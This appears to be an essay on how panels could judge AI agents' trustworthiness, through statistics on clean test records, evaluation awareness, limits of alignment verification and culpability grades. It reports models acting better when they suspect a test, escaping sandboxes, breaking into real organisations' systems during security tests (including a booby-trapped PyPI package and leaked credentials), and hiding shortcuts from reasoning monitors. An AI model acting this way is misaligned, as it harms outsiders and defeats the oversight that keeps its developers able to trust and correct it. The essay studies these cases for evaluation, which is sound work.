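If a judge and a jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 77% of the time, p could be about 0.87. It could also be about 0.13, because a judge and a jury who were usually wrong would agree just as often, so agreement alone can't establish accuracy. Spencer treats 87% as an upper limit on the jury's accuracy, since a judge and a jury who hear the same evidence probably share some mistakes, and judges are probably at least as accurate as juries.

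A more detailed model, which also used ratings of how strong the evidence was, estimated that juries in the later study convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones. About one in ten of the people they convicted was innocent. These estimates are rough, and the 290 trials weren't a representative sample, but they suggest that an error rate of one in eight would be a good result for a jury, even after lawyers for both sides have argued their case about a single act.

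We could apply Spencer's method to AI by having two panels judge the same agents separately. Frequent disagreement would show that at least one panel was unreliable, but frequent agreement could mean either that both were accurate or that the same charming manner had won over both.

Adding jurors reliably helps only if each juror does better than chance on the bad agents as well as on the good ones. Being right more than half the time overall is not enough. Suppose half the agents before a jury are good, and each juror approves 90% of the good ones but recognises only 40% of the bad ones. Each juror is then right 65% of the time. A jury of 11 approves almost all the good agents but recognises only about 25% of the bad ones, so it is right about 62% of the time, less often than a single juror. A jury of 101 would recognise only about 2% of the bad agents. Doing better than chance on bad agents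 is hardest when they are skilled at appearing good.

### Who is fit to judge

If ordinary jurors aren't reliable enough, we might appoint moral experts, but they would be hard to identify. Only someone who doesn't need advice on a hard moral case can tell whether the advice is right. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Weather forecasters don't have it, because anyone can check a forecast the next day. Requiring moral experts to live by their own advice wouldn't solve the problem, because fanatics do that too.

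I think the problem is real but only partial, because recognising a good moral argument is often easier than thinking of one. A woman planning her elderly father's care may not notice that the plan gives him no say, but see at once that this matters when a friend mentions it. People can also notice when an adviser contradicts herself, gets the facts wrong or stands to profit. However, these checks are weakest in difficult cases, which are the ones we would want an expert for.

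A further problem is that an AI defendant may reason about morality better than the jurors do. Lazar thinks models are already better than people, including philosophers, at identifying what matters morally in a written case. In a newer test with 1,000 cases, adding irrelevant details or a surrounding chat had little effect on which features the models picked out. He acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones. Still, if a model and a jury disagree about a hard case, we can no longer assume that the model is wrong.

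*Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (Prewitt, 2024) concludes that we could never be confident that an AI judges values better than we do. A chess player can trust an engine's moves because the rules settle who wins, but nothing comparable settles a moral disagreement. If we ask users whether the AI is wiser than people, we assume that the users judge well. Asking wise people instead requires us to know who is wise.

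This seems right about a jury's power to certify that a model is wiser than the jurors. But a jury can find faults in a reasoner more sophisticated than itself, so Prewitt goes too far in arguing that attempts to measure how good AI is at moral judgement will never produce anything worth taking seriously. Lazar and his colleagues gave models requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, along with requests that deserved a refusal. OpenAI's models refused nearly all kinds of request at similarly high rates, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both the harmless and the harmful ones. Jurors don't need to be wiser than these models to see that the models often fail to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

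Jurors who could never match an accountant's skill can still establish that money went from a client's account into the accountant's own. They may find it harder to judge the accountant's explanation. Likewise, an AI model that can out-argue jurors may also be good at excusing itself. This is a reason to give more weight to what an agent did than to its explanation of why.

### Whether there is a correct answer

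Condorcet's theorem assumes that a jury's verdict can be correct or incorrect, and some people doubt that moral verdicts can be either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't require moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that a society has constructed is enough, if it existed before the jury voted. If the vote itself made an agent good, the jury could never be wrong, so a larger jury could not be more accurate.

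The question put to the jury must also be clear. If some jurors vote on whether an agent behaves acceptably and others on whether it deserves credit, the majority verdict doesn't answer either question.

Jurors can still hold different moral theories when the question is clear. Lazar asks only that a model's answers be reasonable because, like the political philosopher John Rawls, he expects citizens of a free society to disagree about deep moral matters. A jury could apply the same standard to an agent's conduct. A utilitarian may think the shop's agent should mention the double charge because this makes the customer better off, and a Kantian may think so because the money is hers, but both can find hiding the mistake unreasonable. Civil juries already decide whether a driver took reasonable care without first agreeing on a theory of ethics.

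Whether the verdict can be relied on then depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means whatever the jurors' society accepts, a jury of Huckleberry's neighbours would have condemned him for helping Jim. Lazar also requires good reasoning, which gives some protection, but the neighbours would have thought their reasoning was good. A standard of reasonableness allows people who disagree to reach a verdict together, but it doesn't correct a prejudice they all share.

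A verdict can also conflict with the jury's own findings. Suppose three jurors agree that the agent wronged the customer if it knew about the double charge and had a duty to mention it.

| Juror | Did the agent know? | Did it have a duty to tell her? | Did it wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of jurors thinks the agent knew, and a majority thinks it had a duty to tell her, but a majority also denies that it wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the better procedure depends on what the jurors are good at. If they are better at judging what the agent knew and what its duties were than at judging the case as a whole, they should vote on those two points and derive the verdict from the results.

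### Particular charges and whole characters

Courts give juries narrow questions partly so that the defendant can answer the charge. A man accused of taking money from a till on Tuesday night can show that he was in another town. If the charge were that he was a bad man, it is hard to see what evidence he could offer.

American federal courts also limit the use of character evidence to show that somebody committed a particular act. Under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits*, 2023), a prosecutor generally can't argue that a man probably stole this time because he is dishonest or has stolen before. The court may admit evidence of an earlier theft for another purpose, such as showing that he had a plan or didn't take the money by accident. A criminal defendant may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, but the prosecutor may then offer evidence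 against it.

The official notes to the rule quote a California law commission, which called character evidence "of slight probative value" and warned that it could be very prejudicial. In the commission's view, such evidence distracts jurors from what happened and tempts them to reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the evidence shows. According to the notes, the rule rests more on history and experience than on logic. But the commission's low opinion of character evidence fits Harman and Doris's doubts about whether people have consistent characters.

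The same temptation could affect a panel judging an AI. A juror who has found a model kind and patient for months may read a false statement in a transcript as an honest mistake, while one who dislikes AI companies may read it as a lie. The panel could reduce this risk by deciding what happened in each transcript before learning which model produced it.

Rule 404 doesn't prevent a court from judging character when character is itself the question. One example in the notes is a claim that somebody negligently entrusted a vehicle to an incompetent driver, which a court can't decide without considering what the driver was like. Someone who gives an AI agent control of a shop's accounts is in much the same position as the vehicle's owner, so we can't avoid judging the agent's dispositions. But the court needs to know only whether the driver was fit to drive, which is a much narrower question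 than whether the driver was a good person.

A verdict on a whole character depends on many findings, and each one adds a chance of error. Spencer puts the upper limit of jury accuracy at 87%. If a verdict depended on ten findings, each that accurate and with independent errors, all ten would be right only about 25% of the time. The overall impression can still be right despite a few mistakes, but nine correct findings about small courtesies wouldn't make up for missing one serious deception.

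A panel would therefore do better to begin with specific charges, such as that the agent told a customer it had sent her refund when its records showed it hadn't. That charge has a correct answer, the panel can examine the records, and the developer can try to explain them. The panel should consider what the findings suggest about the agent's dispositions only after it has settled several such charges, and it should limit its conclusion to the job in question. It might reasonably find the agent fit to handle small refunds without supervision, but make no finding about whether the agent should control the shop's bank account.

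## How much a record of good behaviour proves

Before finding a shop's agent fit to handle small refunds, a panel will usually look at how the agent handled earlier ones. A record with no failures is the easiest to interpret.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose the agent has the same unknown chance p of failing at each refund, and a failure at one refund makes failure at the next neither more nor less likely. Its probability of getting through n refunds without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the solution of

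(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean refunds, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the agent handles a million refunds a day for a large chain, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take three million clean trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1,600 a day.

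Three thousand trials can also amount to far fewer. A tester may write 30 situations and run each one 100 times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given situation, the tester really has 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. Most agents vary from run to run, so the effective number of trials is somewhere between 30 and 3,000. But Libert and colleagues found that a change of wording can reverse what an agent does, so a tester who uses only one wording could repeat the test for a year and miss a failure that another wording would reveal.

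The tests also have to resemble the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, which failed in new ways when staff began to use it. The tests before its release had missed these failures, and the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in both the mix and length of tasks. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm at each step, it would do harm in 0.2% of 20-step tests but in about 18% of 2,000-step jobs.

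Finally, a failure enters the record only if somebody notices it. A customer who never spots a double charge won't complain when the agent keeps the money. If the shop discovers only half of the agent's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd, traditionally called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. To challenge Socrates, Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would do the same, because people are just only for fear of the consequences. Even if this is false of most people, it is true of some, and their records may be as clean as anybody's until they can do wrong without being caught.

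OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a stock trader who breaks the law but covers his tracks so well that he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more successful.

We can calculate how far a clean record should reassure a judge who has this possibility in mind. Take two hypotheses about the shop's agent. Either it is good and never misbehaves, or it is a pretender, which behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. The judge starts out thinking these equally likely. Testers then put the agent through 1,000 acts, and each has a 2% chance of going unrecognised as a test. At each act, the pretender has a 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% chance of misbehaving, so its chance of a clean record is

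0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135.

A good agent is certain to have a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.135, or about 7.4. The judge's belief that the agent is good should rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 88%. Small changes in the assumptions can change this result greatly.

| Chance that a test goes unrecognised | Chance that the pretender then misbehaves | Its chance of a clean record over 1,000 acts | Belief in goodness afterwards |
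|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.135 | 88% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.606 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.905 | 52% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.819 | 55% |
| 0 | any | 1 | 50% |

If the pretender recognises every test, the judge learns nothing from its clean acts, whether there are 1,000 or a billion. A patient pretender, which misbehaves only when the prize is large, is almost as hard to expose. But passing 30 tests that a pretender had no chance of recognising would raise the judge's belief that the AI is good to about 96%, so a few well-disguised tests are stronger evidence than 1,000 ordinary ones.

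In practice the judge won't know how many tests the pretender would recognise. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to recognise all of them or to miss 2%. The probability that a pretender would have a clean record is then the average of 1 and 0.135, and her belief rises only to 64%. More tests of the same kind can never raise it above 67%, because they cannot rule out a pretender that recognises them all.

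### Whether AI systems can recognise a test

Models now commonly recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

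Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores show what the models can recognise when asked. A model at work may not consider the question, but models often raise it unprompted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's warning that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

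To count as a pretender, a model would also have to behave better because it recognised the test, and some models do. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, edited models' reasoning text. The models lied, withheld information and secretly broke rules more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The same team had trained OpenAI's o3 model against these covert acts and cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model mention tests more explicitly, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

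A small experiment on a newer model points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may also have led the model to conclude that its users didn't want shortcuts, though an honest worker would have avoided this one without being told.

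Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models heeded warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and only 5% to 24% of real ones. They probably did worse because they often misunderstood the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick.

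A simple pretender wouldn't behave that way, so this is some evidence that these models weren't pretending to respect warnings. It also shows that a poor test record can be misleading. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

A model may behave better in tests for an innocent reason. Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model did so and, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suspected that recognising a test simply brought the model's ethical principles to mind. Similarly, a driver who slows down on seeing a police car may not drive dangerously the rest of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases but was still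 at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Most of its good conduct therefore probably didn't depend on recognising the test. Unfortunately, developers don't always report this comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The company gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

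### One grave wrong among many kindnesses

So far every act has counted equally, but a judge may have to weigh 10,000 polite replies against one theft. We don't judge people by adding up their good acts and subtracting the bad ones. A surgeon who has saved 300 patients and murdered one is a murderer, and no hospital would keep him on. Saving the 300 doesn't offset the murder, because he could have saved them without killing anybody.

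The likelihood ratio gives a similar answer when the question is what the agent is like. Suppose a good agent is polite in 99% of conversations and a dishonest one in 98%. Each polite conversation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. These conversations are not independent evidence. If they were, 1,000 of them would multiply the odds that the agent is good by more than 25,000, which is absurd. Plenty of swindlers are polite, and once a judge knows that the agent is polite, she learns almost nothing more about its goodness from further polite conversations.

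Suppose a good agent would falsify the shop's accounts once in 100,000 opportunities, and a dishonest one once in 1,000. A single falsified account then has a likelihood ratio of 1/100, so a judge who was 99% sure the agent was good should now be only about 50% sure. To restore her confidence, the agent would have to do things that a dishonest agent probably wouldn't, such as reporting a costly mistake of its own that nobody would otherwise have found.

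Developers already give rare, serious acts this sort of weight. In the report it published with Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", despite an enormous number of uneventful conversations. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

#### Recent and distant acts

A person's conduct twenty years ago counts for less than last year's because people change. A trained network stays the same between versions, so its first month in use is as informative as its latest, provided its instructions, tools and work are the same. Earlier evidence should instead be discounted when a new version is released. If each new version halves the value of all earlier trials, and every version passes 1,000, the total can never be worth more than 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000 trials.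 By the rule of three, a product with no failures in fifty versions would still have an upper limit of 0.15% on its failure rate.

#### Stakes and temptation

Good behaviour is informative when a worse agent would have been tempted to behave differently. An AI agent may have no use for money but a strong tendency to finish its task. Anthropic therefore ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. In most scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

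Mythos 5.2's restraint is much better evidence than a clean record of answering questions, because the temptation was real. But it was also among the models that most often suspected a test, so its restraint might come from a better disposition, from being better at recognising sandboxes, or from both. To tell which, testers would need to compare its behaviour in runs where it suspected a test with its behaviour in runs where it didn't.

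An agent that is honest about £5 refunds may not be honest about £5 million, where a mistake about its character would do the most harm. Its record usually contains few cases that large, so the rule of three gives only a very weak upper limit on its failure rate in them. After twenty clean transfers of £5 million, that rate could still be as high as about 14%.

#### Luck

In 1976, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper on what they called moral luck. Two drivers neglect to check their brakes. One can't stop in time when a child runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. We blame the first driver far more, although the only difference between them was whether a child ran in front of the car. Nagel thought that judging this way conflicts with a belief most of us hold, that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Williams emphasised that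 even a driver who hit the child through no fault of his own would feel a regret that no bystander would share.

Two copies of one AI model, given the same instructions, might each delete what looks like an old backup without checking it. Suppose one backup was worthless and the other held a clinic's only patient records. The clinic has a claim to compensation, but the copies have the same disposition and differ only in luck, so a judge deciding whether to trust the model should count both deletions as failures. If one careless deletion in 50 destroys something useful, an agent that never checks has a 36% chance of making 50 deletions without doing any damage, and it would then look careful to a judge who counted only harm.

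Nagel also described luck in the situations people face. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a quiet and harmless life if he had left Germany in 1930. An AI agent that has only summarised recipes has had this kind of luck, and it deserves neither credit nor suspicion for what it would have done if it had been given a bank's passwords.

### The argument that no record can help

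The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the problem is much deeper than luck or well-disguised tests. In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that no amount of testing can show that a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour reliably fits human values.

1. To know that a model is aligned, we have to know how it would behave in conditions that haven't arisen yet.
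2. All our evidence is a finite set of observations, either of what the model has done or of the activity inside its network.
3. For every aligned pattern of behaviour that fits these observations, infinitely many misaligned patterns fit them equally well.
4. Observations that fit two hypotheses equally well give no reason to prefer one to the other.
5. So no finite record can favour "aligned" over "misaligned".

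Arvan illustrates the third step with two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Every true answer before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the example works with any future date.

The argument adapts a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who defined things as "grue" if they are green when examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so it isn't obvious why we should expect the next one to be green. Arvan also draws a stronger conclusion, that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because there are so many more misaligned patterns.

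### The formal results of 2026

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a narrower claim. A test can observe only a finite set of interactions, and a model's behaviour may depend on signals that it is in a test. Call two hypotheses about the model θ and θ′. Testers can't distinguish them if, for every set of results D that the test could produce,

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′).

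The likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever the test result. A perfect score shows that the model is one of those that behave well under the test conditions, but not which one. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. Such models can therefore exist, but Santos-Grueiro built this one deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

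This result is the bottom row of the table above, where the pretender recognises every test. In the other rows, a clean record is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, so the testers can learn something from it. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests are informative and objects only to treating them as proof of how a model would behave everywhere.

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether any procedure could certify that an AI system is aligned, as a mathematician can certify that a sorting program will sort every list. The procedure would have to be sound, meaning it certifies no misaligned system; general, meaning it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system; and tractable, meaning the time it needs stays manageable as the network grows. Agarwal proves that no procedure can have all three properties, although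 any two are possible together.

A check of everything a network could do would cover every input and be sound, meaning it would never approve a bad system, but it would be far too slow. A check of a limited range of inputs can be sound and quick, but it shows nothing about how the network handles other inputs. Scoring a model with a second model trained on human ratings is quick and works for any input, but it will sometimes approve a bad system.

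Part of Agarwal's proof assumes that two networks could give identical outputs for every possible input and still differ in how aligned they are. This is a strange assumption about trust, because neither network could then betray us in a situation where the other wouldn't, though they might respond differently to further training. The other parts of the proof don't need this assumption. The conclusion is also less alarming than it sounds, because nobody has a certificate of this kind for a pilot or a babysitter. Agarwal says that limited and probabilistic assurance is still possible, and that is what a judge was hoping for anyway.

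### What survives the reply

Arvan's reasoning would rule out every prediction from experience, including that your breakfast will nourish you. Everything you know about an old friend fits the hypothesis that she is honest, but it also fits the hypothesis that she will be honest only until next Tuesday. By Arvan's reasoning, you would therefore have no reason to trust her on Wednesday.

The argument goes wrong between the fourth step and the fifth. A clean record can't favour a good model over a perfect pretender, but perfect pretenders are only some of the misaligned models a judge should consider. Suppose she gives a probability of 50% to a good model, 45% to a bad one whose faults would show up in ordinary testing, and 5% to a perfect pretender. A long clean record almost rules out the second possibility. That leaves the other two in the ratio 50 to 5, so her probability that the model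 is good rises to about 91%. The record is therefore evidence that the model is aligned rather than misaligned, even though it doesn't help her tell a good model from a perfect pretender.

Infinitely many hypotheses can share a small probability, so the number of misaligned patterns doesn't matter in the way Arvan supposes. If a judge gives a 2.5% probability to the model turning bad next year, 1.25% to the year after, and half the previous year's probability to each later year, the total never exceeds 5%. There are also infinitely many harmless patterns, such as always telling the truth but using more semicolons from 2030 on.

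Arvan's remedy also depends on learning from finite records. He thinks we can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through policing and social pressure that deter and correct bad behaviour. But our evidence that policing works is how people have behaved under it so far. If past behaviour were no guide, we couldn't know that deterrence would work tomorrow.

A clean record still can't take the judge from 91% to 100%, because however long it grows, it doesn't change her initial ratio of 50 to 5. How much that matters depends on how sure she needs to be, and on whether 5% was a sensible figure for a perfect pretender.

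Arvan has a good answer to the comparison with emeralds. An emerald has nothing to gain by turning blue, whereas a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until it had enough power to stop. A change on an arbitrary date is far-fetched, but a model's behaviour could change when nobody is watching or nobody can switch it off, much as Gyges did wrong once he could make himself invisible. Testers can sometimes simulate a situation in which nobody is watching, but they cannot safely give a model real control of a country's power stations to see what happens.

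We face the same gap with people, since nobody knows for certain how a new president will use the army. But thousands of people have gained power before, we know roughly how often it went badly, and the new president has the same kind of mind they had. We have no such history for AI models. To lower the estimated chance of a perfect pretender from 5% to 1%, a judge therefore needs a different kind of evidence, about what the model is aiming at when it behaves well.

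## How an AI's intentions can be judged

Juries infer what people intended without direct access to their minds. They may conclude that a man meant to poison his wife because he bought the poison, asked about the dose and had already sold her car. The law makes this easier by not requiring a full account of his motives. The jury has to decide which of a few grades of fault applies to him, and a judge can ask the same question about an AI agent.

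### Four grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, defines four grades of culpability. A person causes harm purposely if they are trying to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't.

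Nobody knows whether an AI model is aware of anything in the way people are. But a system can contain information about a harm, and that information can affect what it writes and does, whether or not it has experiences. A tester can therefore look for a working equivalent of each grade. Suppose a manager tells the shop's agent to clear the complaints queue by Friday, and the agent deletes the whole queue, including one customer's valid claim for £40.

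| Grade | What the agent was doing | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deleting the claim so that the shop wouldn't have to pay | If a copy of the claim survives elsewhere, the agent deletes that too |
| Knowledge | Emptying the queue, having worked out that she would lose her money | It leaves the copy alone, but still deletes the claim when told outright that she will lose £40 |
| Recklessness | Deleting complaints unread, having noted that some might be valid | It carries on as the signs of valid claims get stronger, and may stop only when there is no doubt |
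| Negligence | Deleting complaints without considering whether any were valid, though the folder was called "Refunds owed" | It stops as soon as somebody raises the possibility |

Negligence is the easiest grade of fault to apply to a machine, because it compares conduct with a standard and doesn't require a particular state of mind. The standard is hard to choose, however, because a reasonable person would notice some things that a model can't detect and miss others that it can. One solution is to show the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model, with no task to finish, and see what it detects.

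One act can also involve several grades. A man who fires into a hedge for fun fires on purpose, but he may be only reckless about the child behind it.

### Four break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a long assessment of the models' conduct.

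All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises built by an outside firm, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. They said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models had been told to break into a machine, so the question is how they responded to signs that some of the machines belonged to strangers.

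The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain software package. No package by that name existed yet, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a booby-trapped one on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could create an email account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

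Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its intended target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the target. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted a user's account. An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, decided after long deliberation that it was working inside a sealed replica of the internet, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

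The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic has studied this incident only briefly.

### Changing the facts

If an agent acts for a reason, taking the reason away should change what it does. Anthropic tested this by going back to a chosen point in a transcript, editing what the model had just seen, and rerunning the model from there many times.

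In about 11% of unedited reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged in its reasoning text that the target might be real just before it committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, such as genuine security certificates, this rose to 88%. But the model kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns either way. It abandoned its original route to publication only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

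Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and its behavior depended on whether it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

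When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that it attacked its neighbours because it had no other way to finish, rather than from any interest in attacking them.

These experiments are the best evidence about the models' reasons, because they don't depend on anything the models said about themselves. But the tester has to change the right fact. If Anthropic had varied only the signs that the situation was real, Opus 4.7 would have looked as if nothing would make it stop. The reruns also begin partway through a long transcript, so the model may be continuing a pattern, and in the longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' replies.

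### The reasoning text

A tester can use a model's reasoning text to choose which facts to change. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a test in which Google's model of that name decided against tampering with a piece of software because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reasoning sounds like that of Kant's grocer, who is honest because it is good for business. A tester should repeat the case with no prospect of a paper being written.

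The text can also show that a model considered a risk, which separates recklessness from negligence. While trying to register with PyPI, Mythos 5 remarked that the site's defences against bots suggested it was on the real internet. At the next step, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's systems. It then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

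But a model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into a question. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning text mentioned relying on the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for illegitimate shortcuts also reached the model's reasoning text. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that text, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair measure, the number of unmentioned shortcuts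 roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning text, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

A judge who read only the reasoning text would have thought the first model was reforming. The run was small and did not produce a released model, but it shows how a developer could train away the evidence of a fault while the fault got worse. Newer models can also alter their reasoning text more easily when asked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to do so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for an earlier model, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

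The high-minded reasons an AI gives are also weak evidence of its intentions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. AI judges sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to abstract principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with only about 20% of people, and each model reasoned in much the same way about every dilemma. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally produces such talk.

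The stages don't fully support that conclusion. A model does not develop through childhood, and a professor of ethics might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. A more relevant finding is that most models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave lofty reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Even this is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg determined people's stage by their reasons and thought that people at any stage might decide either to steal the drug or to leave it. A better test would remove the consideration that the model cites and check whether its choice changes.

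Persuasive reasoning text can mislead a judge even when nobody has trained the model to produce it. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors read the Mythos 5 transcript and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning text repeatedly described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that text and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A human jury could protect itself by reading the actions before the reasoning.

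### The model's account of itself

Investigators can also question the AI itself. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

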